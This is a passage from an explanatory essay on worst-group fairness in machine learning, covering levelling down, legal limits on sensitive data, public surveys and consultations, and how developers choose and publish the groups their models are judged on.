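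These critics, who work on language technology, fear that this tolerance excuses companies' common practice of building products for young, urban English speakers first, on the understanding that everyone else will benefit later. They say that everyone else often doesn't. They describe a Danish speech recognizer, built from recordings of people aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities, that worked well for that group and terribly for others. They offer three reasons to care about relative performance.

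Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a feedback loop in which badly served people leave. Suppose 100 young and 100 old people join in each round, and the share of each group that stays equals the recognizer's accuracy for that group. With the equal recognizer, each group settles at 500 users. With the unequal one, there are about 526 old users and 5,000 young ones. Old people are slightly better off and more numerous than with the equal recognizer, but their share of the users falls from 50 to under 10 percent. If the company trains its next model on average loss, it will have little reason to serve them well. If it keeps using max-min with the same groups, their share matters much less.

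The critics also argue that a large gap suggests a model relies on shortcuts. If young film reviewers use "fast-paced" as praise and older ones don't, a model that learns the word as a sign of approval will fail when the audience changes. This is a reason to investigate a gap, but some gaps exist because one group's data are noisier. Even when there is a shortcut, making the model worse for the young wouldn't remove it.

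Their remaining reason is that the best-served users write the early reviews, which raise everyone's expectations and leave other users disappointed. How much this matters depends on whether people hear about those reviews and have an alternative. Relative accuracy matters more directly when people compete. If applicants dictate their answers in a timed job test, a speech recognizer that improves a little for old applicants and a lot for young ones could keep some old applicants from being hired.

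Rawls's theory is stricter about inequality than the max-min rule alone. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls judged gains against equal division, and thought it was not enough for everyone to gain from an unjust starting point. A company that defends a gap on Rawlsian grounds would therefore have to show that the worst-served users do better than they would under an equal arrangement, and a promise to support their language eventually doesn't show that.

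### Levelling down

Trying to reduce gaps risks levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. A developer could close the 17-point gap between young and old speakers by adding noise to young people's recordings until the recognizer was 81 percent accurate for both. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that imposing such a change in the name of fairness would be unreasonable, especially when the groups concerned reject it. This could happen in practice, because standard group fairness criteria require some measure to be equal across groups, and a developer can meet them by making one group's results worse.

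Under max-min, the recognizers with and without the added noise tie, because the lowest accuracy is 81 percent in both. A developer needs a second rule to choose between them, such as comparing average accuracy or the next-worst group. Max-min also favors lowering young people's accuracy from 98 to 81.1 percent to raise old people's from 81 to 81.1. That isn't levelling down in the strict sense, because somebody benefits, but many people would find it almost as hard to justify.

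The choice of measure can also hide levelling down. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when only 40 units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but if eight people get five units each, those eight survive. Applying max-min to food leads to equal shares, because the lowest share is then four units instead of zero. Measured in lives, the equal division makes eight people worse off and helps nobody.

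The choice of groups can have the same effect. When Martinez and colleagues lowered their minimum group size on Adult, the accuracy gap between white and Black people almost disappeared, but only because the model became little better than chance for both. Anyone comparing the two models by race would call this levelling down, but by the method's own standard the second model was an improvement, because it protected a smaller subset of people whose incomes the model could not predict.

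## Law, public input and other ways to choose the groups

At present, the developer usually chooses the groups whose results are used to judge a model, such as each race or every subset above a certain size. Legislators, the people the system affects and the general public could also make that choice or share it.

| Who chooses | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Can test which groups improve a model | Have a commercial interest in the result |
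| Legislators and regulators | Have public authority, and courts can review what they do | Use short, broad lists and may reverse course after an election |
| Affected people | Know which errors hurt them | Need time and organization, and someone must decide who is affected |
| General public | Gives everybody a say | May overlook small or unfamiliar groups |

Only developers can easily find out by experiment which training groups work. Alloula and colleagues helped a badly served subgroup by training on groups other than the ones with unequal accuracy. Nobody could have identified those training groups without access to the model and data. But developers have a reason to avoid any grouping that makes their product look bad, and they can hide the choice in a stopping time or a value of α that customers never see. One answer is for an outside body to name the groups for which a model must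 work well and let the developer train on whatever groups achieve that.

### Protected characteristics

Anti-discrimination laws already define groups by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, that lenders and employers generally may not use to make decisions. The list varies by law. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color and national origin in programs that receive federal money (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2025). It does not include sex, age, income or dialect, so a developer who copied its list would have no group for poor users.

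The law must also define what counts as unfair to a listed group. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, by the National Law Review's definition, occurs when a neutrally worded policy disproportionately affects people with a protected characteristic, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a lender's model never sees race but rejects everyone who has moved in the past two years, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Under a disparate-impact rule, the lender would need a legitimate business reason. Worst-group loss by race is closely related to disparate impact because both depend on results rather than intentions.

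US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when an executive order directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical account by NCLC. The Justice Department dropped it from its Title VI regulations that December. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did the same for credit, with a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

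The health department removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in July 2026 without first inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. By August the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The housing department has proposed removing its own disparate impact rules and leaving the courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act.

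Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them. It argues that the state is forcing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). On the other side, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over its new rule on October 29, 2026, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

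These changes affected whether unequal results for the listed groups are a legal problem, but not which characteristics are protected. A developer who takes the groups from the law therefore still has to decide which law to use, and from which year. The bankers' argument also applies to group DRO. A lender that gives Black applicants' data extra weight in training could face a claim of disparate treatment, while one that ignores unequal results could break New Jersey's rules.

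Agencies also shape the groups through the forms they issue. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the finer categories of race and ethnicity, as well as LGBTQIA+ ownership, from the data that lenders must report on small businesses. Merging categories, like merging tasks, can hide the worst-served group because a low error rate in one subgroup offsets a high one in another.

### Limits on collecting sensitive data

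A developer who uses the groups listed in law may still be unable to find out who belongs to each one. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars US lenders from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with credit, with some exceptions. Lenders must request some of this information for many home loans, so a mortgage lender may have data that a credit card company lacks.

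Lenders may also ask to test their own compliance. They must tell applicants why they are asking, that answering is optional, and that the lender may not discriminate based on the answer or a refusal to give one. A lender that plans to fill in missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames must disclose that too. A separate rule governs how lenders may use the information, so having it does not by itself entitle them to train on it.

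The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or age, so a developer can group people by sex or age under the ordinary data-protection rules but needs an exception to group them by race or religion.

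The EU's AI Act originally provided such a justification only for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to the organizations that use AI systems. Its stated reason is that bias can also arise elsewhere, for example in a tool that scores applications for public permits. The full wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and sets six conditions:

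1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, could not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures restrict reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
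6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 4a mentions correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it seems to allow training with group labels and not only measuring results. It does not say which groups to compare, and it does not require the newly covered organizations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the same amendment delayed many of the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. EDRi objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. In January, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked to keep the requirement that such data be processed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text kept it.

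Experiments on latent groups have some legal relevance because of the first condition. If a method without group labels worked equally well, a developer would struggle to show that collecting the labels was necessary. But JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 40 points when researchers chose its settings by average accuracy, which supports the case for collecting at least a small labelled sample.

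### When a developer infers the group instead

Such limits explain much of the appeal of latent groups. A lender that may not ask about race can still give extra weight to applicants its first model misjudged. But inferring a group can do the same harm as recording it. Suppose a tenth of a service's users belong to a religious minority, and a clustering method puts 60 percent of them in one cluster along with 2 percent of everyone else. About 77 percent of the people in that cluster then belong to the minority. Anyone who has the list of people in the cluster can use it to target the minority, and will wrongly target the other 23 percent as well.

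People who are never asked which group they belong to also cannot decline to answer, or correct a label they don't know about. European law already recognizes part of this problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, using a cluster that reveals religion may need as much justification as using a data column that records it.

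How serious this is depends on whether the developer keeps the inferred groups. JTT needs its error set only during training, and the developer can then delete it. A chatbot that gives each user type different answers needs to know a person's type each time that person asks something, so the developer has a reason to keep the list. Clusters based on preferences may also correlate with political opinions, one of the GDPR's special categories, even if the developer only meant to learn who prefers short answers.

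### Private worst-group training

The trained model can reveal information too. Differential privacy limits this by ensuring that no single record changes the result of training very much. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results. A training procedure M is differentially private if

$$P(M(D)\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in O)+\delta.$$

If ε and δ are small, someone who examines the model can hardly tell which of the two datasets produced it. The usual method caps, or "clips", the influence of each example on each training step and then adds random noise. Clipping conflicts with worst-group training, which gives more influence to examples from a group on which the model performs poorly. Multiplying an example's influence by ten has no effect if it is then clipped back to the same limit.

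Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid this by drawing more examples from the struggling group instead of multiplying each example's influence. Suppose each step uses 100 examples from two equally weighted groups, one of 9,000 people and one of 1,000. The procedure draws 50 from each, so a member of the small group is nine times as likely to be drawn. To give everyone the same privacy guarantee, the method clips the small group's examples more tightly. The researchers report much higher worst-group accuracy than with earlier private methods, with no loss in average accuracy.

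Tighter clipping still limits what a small group can gain. In very long training, the cap on each example falls in proportion to how often the method draws from its group. The small group can then influence a step at most one-ninth as much as the large group, however much weight the method gives it. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups may overwhelm a very small one.

The method also needs group labels for training, so it doesn't help a developer who isn't allowed to collect them. Its guarantee protects a person's features and outcome but not their group membership, which may be the most sensitive information in the record.

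### What a survey of public opinion found

If the law leaves the choice open, a developer might ask the public who is disadvantaged. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, did so with 1,193 US residents recruited online. Half read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and half about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the algorithm. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured members of historically marginalized groups over similar people, a "discriminatory" one favoured the historically privileged, and a "fair" one treated everyone equally. The fourth description did not mention groups.

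Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it. The descriptions named no groups. Afterwards, participants wrote down which groups came to mind as historically marginalized in their country:

| Group | Share of participants who named it |
|---|---|
| Racial minorities | 81.6% |
| Women (or men) | 23.1% |
| Low-income people | 15.6% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 12.8% |

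Participants named racial minorities and low-income people more often when they had read about bail, and women and LGBTQ+ people more often when they had read about hiring. A developer who used a single list for every product would miss this difference. In both settings, more liberal participants were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, and in hiring they were also more likely to name low-income people.

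Participants rated the fair algorithm highest in both settings, and its ratings did not vary with politics. For hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. For bail, the effect of politics was not statistically significant, but non-white participants viewed the affirmative algorithm more favourably than white participants did. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalized. Liberals both named more groups and rated the affirmative hiring algorithm higher, which is consistent with this explanation but only shows a correlation.

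A third of the participants first read two paragraphs about historical injustice in hiring or bail, and this had no significant effect on their ratings. The paragraphs described marginalized groups in general, so the study did not test whether facts about a particular group would change people's minds.

The survey shows that no list of groups a developer chooses would represent a shared American view, and that a list drawn up by people with similar politics will probably leave out groups that others would include. It does not show that every list is equally good. Whether a speech recognizer fails speakers of a certain dialect is a factual question, and a group that few people have heard of may have the highest error rate. Participants wrote down only what came to mind, so the 15.6 percent figure does not mean that everyone else thinks poor people face no disadvantage. The sample was also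 two-thirds white and leaned slightly liberal.

People who oppose affirmative algorithms may still welcome worst-group training. The affirmative algorithm favoured one of two similar applicants, whereas a developer who trains on worst-group loss is trying to make fewer mistakes about a group.

### A consultation that forms its own groups

People who take part in a consultation can write proposals as well as vote on them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the results.

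Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, reduces the rows to points on a map, and sorts nearby points into a few clusters. It found two in this consultation. It then scores each statement by estimating the share of each cluster that agrees and multiplying those shares together. A statement that one cluster rejects therefore scores low, even if a larger cluster supports it. This resembles worst-group training, and the result again depends on the groups.

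Suppose 100 people have opinions that fall into clusters of 60, 30 and 10, and they vote on two statements. Ignoring a small correction for clusters with few votes, the scores are as follows:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the cluster of 60 | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement in the cluster of 30 | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement in the cluster of 10 | 10% | 70% |
| Score with three clusters | 0.07 | 0.34 |
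| Score if the two smaller clusters merge | 0.56 | 0.49 |

With three clusters, statement 2 wins easily. If the software produces two clusters from the same votes, statement 1 wins, even though nine of the ten people in the smallest cluster do not agree with it.

The choice of statements matters as much as the number of clusters. If nobody submits a statement about dialect, or a moderator removes it, people who differ only in how they want a chatbot to treat dialect will land in the same cluster. Still, unlike a fixed list of groups, opinion clusters can reveal a division the organizers did not expect, and nobody has to state their race or income. Organizers could guard against a bad clustering by also checking agreement by age, region or other recorded characteristics.

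Affected people can describe needs that neither votes nor losses capture. Hashimoto and colleagues learned only from workers' comments how much help with slang mattered, and a panel of people who speak the dialect could have told them before training. But inviting such a panel requires first deciding that the dialect defines a group, so an open call for complaints also helps. People who have little free time or distrust the company may not respond to either one.

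### Publishing the choice and letting others contest it

A developer can make the choice of groups easier to check, no matter who makes it. Earlier experiments show what these checks could reveal, but not whether companies would act on the results.

The simplest step is for developers to publish the group definitions and the settings that stand in for them, such as α, the reference model's stopping time and the groups in the validation data. A low α made the model for the Adult dataset little better than chance, and a customer who didn't know α might blame the data instead of the developer's choice. Publishing this information takes little work, although detailed results for a very small group could expose its members.

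Someone also needs to check who is in the inferred groups, because a method can score well even when its groups are not the ones expected. JTT's error set on Waterbirds and EIIL's environments on CivilComments both contained something other than the neglected groups, and the researchers discovered this only because they had labels.

Collecting those labels is the main cost of an audit. Estimating a group's error rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 people from that group. If the group makes up 1 percent of users, a random sample would need about 38,500 people to include that many. Article 4a bans giving sensitive data to other parties, which makes outside audits harder, though an auditor could send test code for the developer to run and receive only the totals. The developer must also delete the data, so it may be unable to repeat the audit if somebody disputes the result.

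Reporting results under several partitions would expose reversals like the one in the service with four cells of users. It would also have revealed that the lender turned away every Black woman, if one partition combined race with sex. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A company could also advertise whichever partition makes its model look best. Naming the main partition before training would reduce both problems.

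Outsiders also need a way to challenge the groups and get a reasoned answer. The dispute over COMPAS shows that such challenges need data about many people, because nobody could have found the racial gap in its errors, or the later mistake in ProPublica's processing, from a single defendant's score. A person refused a loan also sees only one decision, so a complaints form is of little use unless the developer publishes results by group. Answering challenges takes staff time and can delay a release, and well-organized groups will probably use the process most. A developer could partly offset their advantage by letting anyone propose a partition and testing a random sample of the proposals.
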